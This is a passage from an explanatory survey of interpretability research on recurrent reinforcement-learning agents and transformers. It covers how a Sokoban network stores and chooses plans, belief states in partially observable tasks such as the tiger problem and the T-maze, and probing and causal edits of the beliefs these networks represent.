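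The network prunes paths using negative values, which walls put into the path channels. The kernels that extend a path also spread these values back along it, which weakens a route that leads nowhere until another can take over. On one large level, a path growing back from the target reached a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. The negative values spread back to an earlier junction, and the path grew from there in the other direction. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall.

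**Choosing between paths.** Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest one wins.

**Acting.** The agent-path channels copy the box's route and also find a path for the agent to reach the box. The next-action channels pick out the mark on the agent's square, and the network spreads this signal over the whole grid for the final layers to read.

The suppression between directions could keep the network from storing both pushes when two boxes have to pass through the same square at different times, say the first to the right and the second downwards. The network avoids this by storing moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead in separate long-term channels, where directions don't suppress each other. The upcoming push to the right suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square, while a long-term channel holds the later push. Once the first box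 has gone through, the suppression ends and the later push moves into the short-term channel.

The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points and, using an automatic method to label the channels, found the same main features in them. In the main network, the competition between directions appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

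### One box with two equal routes

Suppose a box has to go down and to the right to reach its target, with nothing in the way. It can go down first or right first, and both routes are the same length. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network's activations on a level like this.

1. By the second tick of the first move, marks for both routes are visible. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong.
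2. Over the next few ticks, both routes grow, forward from the box and backward from the target. The turning kernels fill in the corners, and negative signals from the target and obstacles stop the marks from running on too far.
3. On the third tick of the second move, "down" wins on the box's square. The two channels suppress each other, but "down" also reinforces itself a little more strongly than "right" does, and this breaks the tie.
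4. The extension kernels pass the result along the routes. The route that starts with "down" stabilises, and the other fades.

Setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both routes active, so suppression between these channels normally removes one of them.

The agent takes more than one move to choose between the two routes. It makes its first move while both are still in the recurrent state, and the network continues to resolve the competition between them when the next board arrives. An explanation of the second move from the second board alone would omit the computation done during the first. But that stored computation comes entirely from the board and the weights, including the tie-break, which comes from the weights rather than the rules of the game.

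The network normally prefers short routes, but its choice can depend on how much of each route is already stored in its recurrent state. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it compares route lengths by writing two partial routes into the starting state, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each route had two squares left to complete, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

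The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, though small differences in strength also have some effect. In a normal game, shorter routes connect first because marks spread at a fixed speed. The preference for short routes therefore comes from how the plan grows, and the path channels don't need to represent length. The experiment also shows that the same board can lead to different actions, depending only on what the network has stored.

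### Erasing the stored plan

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they carry over should do far more damage than erasing what the other channels carry over. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting a channel's earlier value to zero and recomputing it from the previous board only. The channel could then pass on one step of computation but nothing older. This is gentler than deleting the channel, since its values stay close to those that occur in training.

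| Channels that lost their older contents | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Losing path channels does about four times as much damage as losing the same number of other channels, which is good evidence that path channels carry most of the long-term information.

It is harder to say what the 57.6% means for Sokoban as a whole, because of how Guez and colleagues chose the medium levels. A level got into that set because a small agent with its recurrent state reset at every step had failed it ten times. The test therefore uses levels where memory is especially likely to help, and the drop on ordinary levels could be much smaller. (The small agent also had only one layer, so the medium set favours levels that need a lot of computation of any kind.)

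Even on medium levels, the drop measures how much this network relies on its memory, not how much the task requires memory. The network normally solves 76.6% of these levels. The paper's wording could mean a relative drop, which would leave the network solving about 32% without its older path information, or a drop in percentage points, which would leave it solving about 19%. The ResNet, which has no memory, solves 59.4%, more than this network solves in either case without the plan it learned to store.

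A cruder test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the outputs h with their averages on the first tick of every move, the network solved no levels. Doing the same to the cells c lowered its solve rate by only 21%, so most of the information carried between moves must pass through the outputs. But averaged outputs are unlike any that occur in normal play, which may explain some of the drop in performance.

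An agent that loses its plan can usually form a new one. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent onto a detour for four moves on a nearly empty level. As soon as they stopped, it worked out a shorter route from the current board and left the detour. In most other cases, the agent also replaced a bad plan once the interference ended. It could do this because the board still showed everything it needed.

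### Gaps in the explanation

The account passes much of the closure test because it traces the stored paths back to the board and the weights, and forward to the move. Interventions support most of these links. Editing the box-path channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases. This is slightly more than the earlier probe for box moves, which achieved 82.5% when any change of direction counted. Editing the agent-path channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

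Understanding the kernels also let Taufeeque and colleagues predict how to fix a failure. The original network fails on long zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. They saw that the path marks fade as they spread across large boards, and reasoned that stronger kernels should carry them further. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25.

But they describe their own work as a partial reverse-engineering, and the gaps are substantial. Apart from the 21 channels with no label, many of the labels are rough. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 named features, such as where the boxes are and which way they will move. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 66% for the box-path channels, 51% for the agent-path channels and 48% for the combined ones. With features of the current board alone, it fell to between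 13% and 23%. So these channels clearly represent future moves, but the names don't capture everything in them. (The method is simple and would miss rejected routes and gradual changes, so the labels may be better than the correlations suggest.)

Some behaviour also remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but nobody knows how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also make it choose a different plan for no good reason. An explanation of every step of an episode would have to predict these choices.

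Researchers also disagree about whether the network is searching. Bush and colleagues describe its method as a parallel search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it was not a search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out, and picking the best. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once or gave each a value. The number of thinking steps it needed was only weakly related to how much work a standard search program had to do on the same level.

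Their 2025 results removed part of that objection, since the two-route level shows competing plans side by side and a mechanism for choosing between them. They now compare the strength of a path's activations to an estimate of its value, and call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether this counts as evaluating plans depends on how strictly one defines evaluation. The strength of a path's activations reflects whether the path connects and whether it hits a wall, but not how many moves it will take, even though each move lowers the score. Calling the process a search can therefore mislead someone who wants to predict the agent's moves, because an ordinary search for the best route would have chosen the 7-square route over the 13-square route the agent took.

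Finally, the recurrent state may track how much of the episode has passed, a fact about the world that no board shows. In one channel, the values on the outer walls rise steadily during the episode, and the researchers suggest in their notes that this channel tracks time. In another, the value at a single square stays constant for the first half of the episode and then climbs, which could reflect either the time or the expected reward. Training episodes ended at a random point between 91 and 120 steps, so a step count would tell the network roughly how close the end was. Both channels are in the combined-path group, so the test that erased the 59 path channels would have disrupted any step count along with the plan. Ablating the first channel made solutions slightly longer on some levels, but that channel also carries information about future positions, so the result doesn't show that the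 network uses it to track time.

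## Tracking what cannot be seen

A Sokoban network that loses its plan can rebuild it from the board. But an agent that forgets which signal it saw at the start of a maze can't recover it from a corridor that looks the same whichever signal appeared. When different states produce the same observation (aliasing), the recurrent state has to hold the information that distinguishes them. In the Tracker task, for example, it had to hold a mode that the agent saw only once.

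Tracker is fairly easy because one observation determines the mode. Often a single observation only makes some states more likely than others, so the agent has to combine many observations. The standard way to do this is to keep a belief, the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done.

### Updating a belief

Suppose an agent with belief b takes action a and then receives observation o. Its new belief in each state s′ is

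b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · [ Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) ] / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all states s. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Work out how likely s′ is after the action, leaving the observation aside. This is the sum in square brackets.
2. Multiply by the probability of receiving o in s′, so that states that make the observation likely gain weight.
3. Divide by the total over all s′, which is Pr(o | a, b), so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

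The history appears in this formula only through b. The same is true of the probability of the next observation and of the expected reward, which is Σ b(s) · R(s, a). So if two histories lead to the same belief, they give the same probabilities for the next reward and observation, and after that observation they lead to the same updated belief. Repeating the argument at each later step shows that they give the same probabilities for the whole future. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

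Researchers have used beliefs in this way since Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Kaelbling and colleagues describe the result as a new, fully observed decision process whose states are beliefs. Its optimal policy depends only on the current belief, but a table can't list it because there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

A network can store the fixed functions T and O in its weights, but it has to keep the belief, or something that does the same job, in its recurrent state.

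### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of an agent in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with the reward and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

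Listening doesn't move the tiger, so only the observation changes the belief. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. If it hears the tiger there, the belief becomes

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second report of "left" raises it to

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

If the second report is "right" instead, the two cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

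| Reports of "left" minus reports of "right" | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | listen |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | open the right-hand door |

An agent that remembered only the most likely state would do badly here. The tiger is most likely on the left after either one report or two, but opening a door is worthwhile only after two.

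The agent doesn't need to store the belief as a probability, either. The order of the reports doesn't matter, and the optimal policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports. While the agent is listening, the left is ahead by one, the right is ahead by one, or they are level. A memory with three settings can therefore replace a number that could take any value between 0 and 1.

Less reliable hearing requires more memory. If reports are right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.96. Opening a door at a lead of four would gain about 1.5 points on average, but listening further is better. The memory then needs nine settings. Kaelbling and colleagues note that there is no known way to predict from the size of a problem a limit on how much memory an optimal policy will need.

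### How large a belief can get

A belief over n states consists of n probabilities that add up to 1, so n − 1 numbers determine it. The tiger problem has two states, so a belief needs one number. With three states it needs two, and you can draw the belief as a point in a triangle.

Tracking a hidden state can take far more memory than recording a visible one. About 25 bits are enough to record the arrangement on a small Sokoban board, but if the agent couldn't see the board, a belief over all the possible arrangements could take 38,122,559 real numbers.

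Most beliefs that arise in practice are simpler than this. If the agent saw the first board and then played blindfolded, its belief would always put all its probability on a single arrangement, because the rules are deterministic, so the same 25 bits would be enough. A belief also takes fewer numbers to describe if the unobserved variables are independent. Ten doors that may each be locked or unlocked have 1,024 combinations, so a belief about them takes 1,023 numbers in general, but only ten if learning about one door gives no information about the others.

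### Summaries smaller than the belief

An agent can often act optimally with less than the full belief. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues define an information state as a summary zₜ of the history that meets two conditions for every action:

- The expected reward is the same given zₜ as given the whole history.
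- The probabilities of the next summary, zₜ₊₁, are the same given zₜ as given the whole history.

If zₜ meets both conditions, some optimal policy depends on zₜ alone. The conditions resemble those for bisimulation, except that they group histories instead of states. The belief state and the full history both meet them.

Neither condition requires the summary to predict the next observation. An information state can therefore leave out a screen that shows random pictures, just as the wallpaper could be left out in the bisimulation example, although a belief over the full state has to include it.

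A more practical example is a machine that wears down through n conditions, where the operator learns the current condition only by stopping the machine for an inspection. The belief over conditions takes n − 1 numbers, but the operator needs only the condition at the last inspection and the time since then, because these two facts determine the belief. The operator can track them without knowing how fast the machine wears, which is needed to calculate the belief.

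A learned summary will usually meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose it gives the expected reward to within ε, and the probabilities of its own next value to within δ. Subramanian and colleagues prove that over T steps, a policy that is optimal according to the summary loses at most

2 · [ T · ε + (T − 1) · ρ · δ ]

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. Here ρ limits how much the estimated future reward can vary with the summary. If δ is the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, ρ is half the range of the estimated rewards. With 60 steps, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and estimated rewards that range over 10 points, the loss is at most about 1.8 points.

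### The least memory that reproduces a behaviour

An information state has to preserve everything relevant to reward. Only reproducing what a particular agent does may require even less information. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, work out the minimum memory a learner needs to imitate an expert.

One of their tasks shows why the current action is a poor guide to what an agent has to remember. A robot sees two cues, one for which side of an object to grasp and one for which slot to place it in. While it then waits, it acts the same way whatever the cues were, so choosing the current action requires no memory. But the robot has to remember both cues for later, which takes 2 bits. After the grasp it needs 1 bit, and after placing the object it needs none. The robot wouldn't have to remember the slot cue if that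 cue were going to appear again before the robot had to place the object.

To make this exact, Li and colleagues call two histories compatible if they meet two conditions:

- The current observation is the same, and the expert acts in the same way.
- The histories remain compatible after every action and observation that could follow both.

A learner can treat compatible histories as the same without making a mistake. An observation that could follow only one of two histories doesn't make them incompatible, because the learner could tell from it which history it was in.

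The main theorem applies when compatibility is transitive, meaning that if A is compatible with B and B with C, then A is compatible with C. The histories then fall into classes. The minimum memory at step t is the conditional entropy H(Γₜ | Oₜ), the average number of bits needed to specify the class Γₜ once the observation Oₜ is known. A learner that stores exactly the class achieves this minimum at every step. The proof assumes that the expert's behaviour depends only on the history and that the learner reproduces that behaviour perfectly.

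The problem is harder when compatibility isn't transitive. A and B may be compatible only because the next observation will tell them apart, and the same may be true of B and C, while A and C can lead to the same observation and then require different actions. B can share a memory setting with either A or C, but A and C can't share one. If the three are equally likely, the minimum is about 0.92 bits. In general, Li and colleagues prove only upper and lower bounds, and finding the exact minimum means searching over possible groupings. A related difficulty arises in minimising a finite-state machine whose transition table has empty cells.

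They also trained networks to see whether learning can get close to the minimum. In one task, an object has one of up to 512 masses, which affect how the robot's arm moves but never what the expert decides to do, so no memory is required during the grasp. The trained networks carried at most 0.1 bits and succeeded in 91% to 99% of attempts. When the researchers also trained networks to identify the mass, the networks stored up to 8.71 bits.

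These networks had a single discrete code as their only internal memory, and training penalised them for storing information in it. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to carry almost no unnecessary information, but an ordinary recurrent network may well carry more. Learning also became unreliable over long delays. On a standard memory test with a 100-step delay, none of the 32 runs that required two or three bits of memory stored enough information.

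Measurements of an agent's memory can easily miss part of it. Li and colleagues discretised the recurrent state of an ordinary network and found only 1.06 bits in a task that requires 2, because the original, continuous state still carried information between steps. A robot can also store a cue in its pose, for example by leaning left while it waits, and read it back from the next observation.

### Reading beliefs from recurrent networks

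None of these theorems guarantees that training produces a belief. Networks that learned to predict what they would see provided early evidence that it can. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018), Guo, Azar and colleagues had an agent move randomly through a square grid room where it could see only the small area around it. They trained a recurrent network on the agent's observations and actions, then trained a separate classifier to read the agent's position and orientation from the recurrent state.

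At first the classifier spread its probability over many places. When the top wall came into view at step 32 of one episode, the possibilities narrowed to three neighbouring states, and about 20 steps later only one was left. A belief should narrow this way as the agent sees more, but the evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the recurrent state to see what would happen. A spread-out answer can also mean that the classifier failed to read a position that the network had encoded.

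Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied agents that learned from reward instead. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the return from each action, and repeatedly measured the mutual information between the recurrent state h and the correct belief b. For discrete quantities, this is

I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) · log₂ [ p(h, b) / (p(h) · p(b)) ],

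the number of bits that one reveals about the other. It is zero if they are independent. Calculating it directly is impractical for a large recurrent state, so the researchers trained another network to distinguish matching pairs of h and b from mismatched ones, which gives a lower bound.

The experiments used the T-maze and a task called Mountain Hike, where the agent climbs towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In the harder version, the agent doesn't know which way it is facing either. In every task, both the mutual information and the return rose during training.

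| Task | Linear correlation between information and return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, corridor of length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, corridor of length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze of length 50 with 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These correlations don't show that the information caused the higher return, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. It is more telling that the types of network that struggled to learn a task also tended to have less information about the belief.

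In the T-maze without random moves, the belief always puts all its probability on the true state. There are 102 states before the end of the shorter maze, so the belief contains at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

That is far more than the task seems to require. An agent that can see when it has reached the junction only needs to remember which way to turn, which takes one bit. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that estimating returns generally takes more information than choosing the best action. In this maze, discounting makes a treasure 40 steps away worth less than one 5 steps away, so an accurate estimate depends on the agent's position in the corridor. What a network remembers therefore depends on both the actions it has to take and what it learns to calculate.

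To test whether networks also store irrelevant information, the researchers added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received noisy observations of them. During training, the recurrent state's information about these variables fell, while its information about the relevant ones rose. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four added variables in the T-maze, the network still had more information about them than about the relevant part of the state, because the random variables contained much more information.

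### Optimal behaviour without a compact belief

High mutual information shows that a recurrent state contains much of the belief, but the state may also contain a lot else. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test to meta-learning agents, which train on many related tasks so that their recurrent networks learn to adapt to a new task while performing it.

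A simple example is a choice between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. An ideal agent's belief about these chances depends only on the number of wins and losses on each machine. The agent updates this belief after every play and then chooses the best action under it.

Both the ideal agent and the recurrent network are state machines, and they are equivalent if each can simulate the other. Kuo and colleagues trained one network to convert recurrent states into beliefs and another to do the reverse. They measured how far the converted states were from the real ones, and how much the return changed when the actions came from converted states.

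Converting recurrent states into beliefs works if the recurrent state contains the belief, but the reverse conversion works only if the recurrent state contains nothing more. For instance, if a network remembers the order of the wins, nobody can reconstruct its recurrent state from the counts.

Ordinary meta-learning agents came close to the ideal agent's return on the slot machines, but their recurrent states did not match its beliefs well. Earlier work had found the same. The mismatch probably arises because histories that lead to the same belief leave the network in different recurrent states. Kuo and colleagues got a closer match in both directions from agents with an extra part that learns to predict observations and rewards and passes only a small summary to the policy.

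This version also did better on tasks where the agent has to seek out information. In one task, the agent chooses among eleven slot machines. Of the ten ordinary machines, one pays 5 and the rest pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but its payout indicates which machine pays 5, so a payout of 0.3 means machine 3. Only the agents with the predictive part learned to use the eleventh machine reliably.

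The evidence is stronger than a readout of stored information because it also covers updates and actions. The return measurement is close to a causal test because it replaces the state that a policy acts on. But a state converted from a belief replaces the whole state at once, so the test can't show which activations the policy relies on.

Prediction may also have a downside as a training signal. Remembering a randomly drifting variable in the observations helps to predict what comes next, so a network that learns its memory from prediction would tend to keep the variable even though it is irrelevant to reward. By contrast, the networks that Lambrechts and colleagues trained on reward gradually lost information about such variables.

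### Belief geometry in transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes a sequence of symbols called tokens and has no recurrent state. At each position, attention gives it access to earlier tokens, and its layers add their results to a running sum of activations called the residual stream. It could in principle work from the raw history without forming a belief.

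Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and emit a token at each step. The transformers don't choose actions, but the belief update is otherwise the same.

One process had three states, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can occur form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point in the centre.

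A network might show this pattern merely because it predicts the next token well. To separate the two, one needs different beliefs that give the same prediction. Take a process that repeats 0, 1, and a random bit:

- After seeing "01" at an unknown point in the cycle, an observer can be sure that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely.
- After seeing "10", the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, again with equal probability.

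The two beliefs give the same prediction for the next token, but if that token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network that merged the two beliefs could not predict this later token correctly in both cases from its summary alone.

Shai and colleagues ran the comparison on a more complicated process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs appeared only in the activations of all the layers together, not in any single layer.

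This evidence is correlational, and the researchers say they didn't directly test whether the network uses these representations to update beliefs. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-belief process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require this geometry, even if training tends to produce it. The processes had only three to five states. For a board game or natural language, a full belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could only hold a compressed version.

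In the follow-up paper *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how the network computes its beliefs. The exact formula processes tokens one at a time, but attention processes them in parallel. They adapted the equations to this constraint and used them to predict the network's attention patterns, the vectors it uses, and the resulting geometry. The match between theory and observation supports a specific mechanism of approximate belief updating, but it does not test that mechanism by intervening on the network.

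### Changing a belief

A causal test has to replace the represented belief and check whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets out criteria for such tests on transformers trained on data from a known process. The proposed states that a network tracks must predict transitions in new data, and intervening on a state must change the network's predictions as expected. The benchmark also compares the results with those from an untrained transformer.

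*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a transformer that predicts the behaviour of interacting agents. The network represents a belief for each agent in a separate part of the residual stream. The researchers replaced one agent's belief with the one a different sequence would have produced, then compared the new predictions with those Bayes' rule gives for that combination of beliefs. For comparison, they measured the unedited network, an edit that should have no effect, and an unrelated sequence.

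They could replace the beliefs one agent at a time. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave evidence that the network had learned a general relationship between beliefs and predictions rather than memorised particular cases. These results are causal evidence that the network uses its beliefs and that the beliefs split into parts that can be edited separately.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the approach to large language models that pick up a process from examples in their input. The researchers changed the belief representation at one layer, then checked whether later layers and the final output changed to match. They point out that a belief determines the next-token prediction, so part of its representation also represents that prediction. This is a confounding factor because an edit could affect the output through this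 part even if the network never used the rest of the belief.

They therefore also changed beliefs in directions that leave the next-token prediction the same, like the change from "01" to "10" in the example above. These edits had a distinctive effect on the model's later representations, which is causal evidence that the model processes more of the belief than its next prediction requires.

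## Why hidden variables make an episode harder to explain, and when they do not

Comparing two tasks that differ only in whether a variable is hidden helps show what hiding it adds to an explanation.

### One corridor in two versions

An agent walks along a T-shaped corridor and has to turn left or right at the end. A sign shows which way to turn, and left and right are equally likely. Every observation includes the sign in the visible version of the task, but only the first does in the hidden version. The squares of the corridor all look the same, but the agent can see when it has reached the junction.

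The hidden version is the T-maze, which Mila's *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* calls the Passive T-Maze. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues used a corridor of length 75, and the agent has to remember a single bit as it moves along it.

To choose correctly every time, the agent needs a memory that can take at least as many values as there are possible correct choices. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, consider a junction with K branches, each equally likely to be correct, where the final observation doesn't show which one is. If the agent's memory can take M different values there, its chance of choosing correctly is at most M/K (or 1, if M is larger than K), because each value can lead to the right choice for only one branch. With two branches and no memory, M is 1 and the agent succeeds at most half the time.

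A complete explanation of either version has to include how the network recognises the junction and how "the sign says left" becomes a left turn. For the visible version, it also has to include how the network reads the sign from the current observation. For the hidden version, the network reads the sign only once, and the explanation has to add:

1. how the first observation sets a stored quantity to "left" or "right";
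2. what carries that quantity from each step to the next;
3. why the sight of the corridor doesn't overwrite or blur it;
4. how the junction makes the network act on it, and why it has no such effect earlier.

The closure test now has to go back to the first step. An explanation of one update still applies to a corridor of any length, but only if the update preserves the cue almost exactly. A stored signal that loses 1% of its strength at each step still has 90% of it after 10 steps, but only 47% after 75.

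*A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (2021) reports an experiment with nearly this pair of tasks, in which agents learn to go to a different place for each cue. Feedforward layers were enough when the cue stayed visible throughout a trial. When the cue appeared only at the start, the researchers added a bump attractor, a recurrent network whose activity persists after its input ends, and the agents learned this version too. An explanation of these agents also has to account for the bump attractor. The researchers knew where the memory was because they had built it, but when a network learns its own memory, someone has to find it first.

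Some hidden variables don't make an episode harder to explain, because the agent doesn't need to remember them. If the sign pointed left in every episode, training could store "turn left" in the weights. An agent also doesn't need to remember something it will see again before it has to use it. In a robot weighing task that Li and colleagues analysed, the required memory falls from 2 bits to 0 because the next lift reveals the mass again.

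### The same view can lead to different turns

In the hidden version, the agent sees the same junction in every episode but turns left in half of them and right in the other half, so the observation and the weights are not enough to explain the turn. In the visible version, you could explain any step in a recording without looking at the others.

But researchers can also record the recurrent state. The network computes its action from only the observation and the recurrent state, so with both they can explain a step without looking at earlier ones, if they can work out what the recurrent state contains. This is the difficult part because a network may use thousands of numbers to store one useful bit.

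Even when the environment has no hidden variables, a Sokoban network with a cached plan can act differently on identical boards. But with full observability, researchers at least know how much the past should matter. Wang and colleagues could conclude that their networks relied on irrelevant history in fully observed games, because the networks should not have relied on history there at all. They got similar results in partly observed versions of the same games, but found it hard to separate the mistaken reliance from the reliance the task requires.

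Hidden variables can also lead an agent to take actions that make sense only because of the information they reveal. In the Active T-Maze, which Mila defines alongside the passive one, the cue is one step to the left of the start, and the agent gets no reward for going there. To explain that step, you have to refer to the turn the agent will make later, at the end of the corridor.

### What a probe should look for

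Suppose the sign is wrong in 15% of episodes. A probe trained to predict the correct turn from the recurrent state can then be right at most 85% of the time, even if the agent remembers the sign perfectly. Someone who used the true state as the label might conclude that the agent had a poor memory. The belief is a better label because it gives a probability of 0.85 to the side on the sign, which a probe can recover exactly. It also explains the agent's mistakes, which are reasonable given what the agent saw.

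If the sign is always right, the belief is always certain and the two labels are the same, so the distinction matters only when observations leave some doubt. The belief can then be hard to calculate. Lambrechts and colleagues had the transition and observation probabilities for their mountain-climbing task, but still had to approximate the belief with a set of sample states because the climber's position is continuous.

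A network may also organise its memory differently from the belief. Shchendrigin and colleagues place symbols called runes in the corridor, and one kind of rune reverses the cue. An agent can deal with this in two ways:

- It can store the turn it currently has to make and switch it when it meets a rune. This takes two memory states.
- It can keep the original cue and record separately whether to reverse it. This takes four.

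The two agents always make the same turns, but a probe that computes a weighted sum would probably fail to find the correct turn in the memory of an agent that stores the cue and the reversal separately. The correct turn is "right" if either the cue was "right" or a rune reversed it, but not both, and no weighted sum of the two can express that. For a harder set of runes, which can also cancel the next rune or repeat the last one, the numbers of states are 10 and 20. If the agent could see the original cue and every rune at the junction, it wouldn't need to store either version.

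Trained networks also retain information the task no longer requires. In the robot task with two cues, 1 bit is enough after the grasp, but Li and colleagues found networks that succeeded 97% of the time while still carrying 1.38 bits. An explanation based only on what the task requires would leave out the extra information, which might still affect what the robot does.

There is also some disagreement about whether the belief is the right thing to look for. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the belief as a standard reading of the recurrent state but proposes a different one, based on how the expected return changes with the state.

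### Errors that nothing corrects

Suppose the network's representation of the cue has a one in a thousand chance of flipping at each step. In the visible version, the network reads the sign again at every step, so it makes a wrong turn in only 0.1% of episodes. In the hidden version, a flip lasts until the junction unless another flip reverses it, so after 75 steps about 7% of episodes end in a wrong turn. To explain one of these wrong turns, you would have to find the step where the flip happened, which could be anywhere in the corridor.

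*Belief Memory* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that infer conclusions from their observations and store them as facts. A wrong conclusion leads to further errors that reinforce it. The paper proposes storing several candidate conclusions, each with a probability, and updating them as new observations arrive.

But errors don't always persist. Later observations often contain some evidence about the hidden variable, and an agent can sometimes go back and look again. Recurrent networks can also correct some disturbances themselves. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeated the same maze or game level many times without clearing their recurrent state between episodes. The recurrent state settled into a loop that repeated in each episode, and it soon returned to this loop after the state or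 the agent's surroundings were disturbed. When each run was compared with a slightly disturbed copy, the two converged in trained networks but drifted apart in untrained ones.

This kind of repair can't protect a cue from every error. If "left" and "right" converged to the same pattern, the network would forget the cue, so it needs a separate stable pattern for each. If a disturbance is large enough to push the network from one pattern to the other, the wrong cue will then persist as reliably as the correct one would have. The agents in these experiments also faced the same level repeatedly, so their observations may have kept supplying information that the corridor supplies only once.

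### Editing a memory

You can test an explanation of the visible version by repainting the sign, which gives the network observations that occur in ordinary episodes. In the hidden version, once the sign is out of view, you have to edit the recurrent state, which may produce a combination of memory and observation that never occurs naturally. For example, if a robot also stores the cue in its pose and you change its memory to "right" while it is still leaning left, the conflict may make it act strangely. That behavior would be weak evidence of how it normally uses the cue.

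In the plain corridor, you can avoid this by recording two episodes with opposite signs and copying the whole recurrent state from one to the other at step 5. The agent sees the same square in both episodes, so the new combination occurs naturally. In this respect, hidden variables are easier to edit than visible ones. If you edit a network's representation of a wall it can see, the next observation shows the wall again, whereas nothing in the corridor contradicts the new cue.

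Copying the whole state doesn't show which activations store the cue, though. It also requires two episodes that look the same at some step but differ in the hidden variable. Such pairs are much harder to find in a complicated world than in a corridor.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Researchers have partly explained some agents that need far more than one bit. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents trained to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, but no information about walls or furniture.

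The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses that were new to them. Their average path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means taking the shortest path every time and failures count as zero. A hand-written wall-following algorithm, given the better direction around each wall, scored 46%.

The agents depend on memory. An agent whose recurrent state could draw on only the current observation almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving as the state could draw on more past observations, up to about 1,000 steps.

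Some of the information in the agent's memory is easy to name. For example, the agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the recurrent state are enough for a simple classifier to detect collisions with 96% accuracy.

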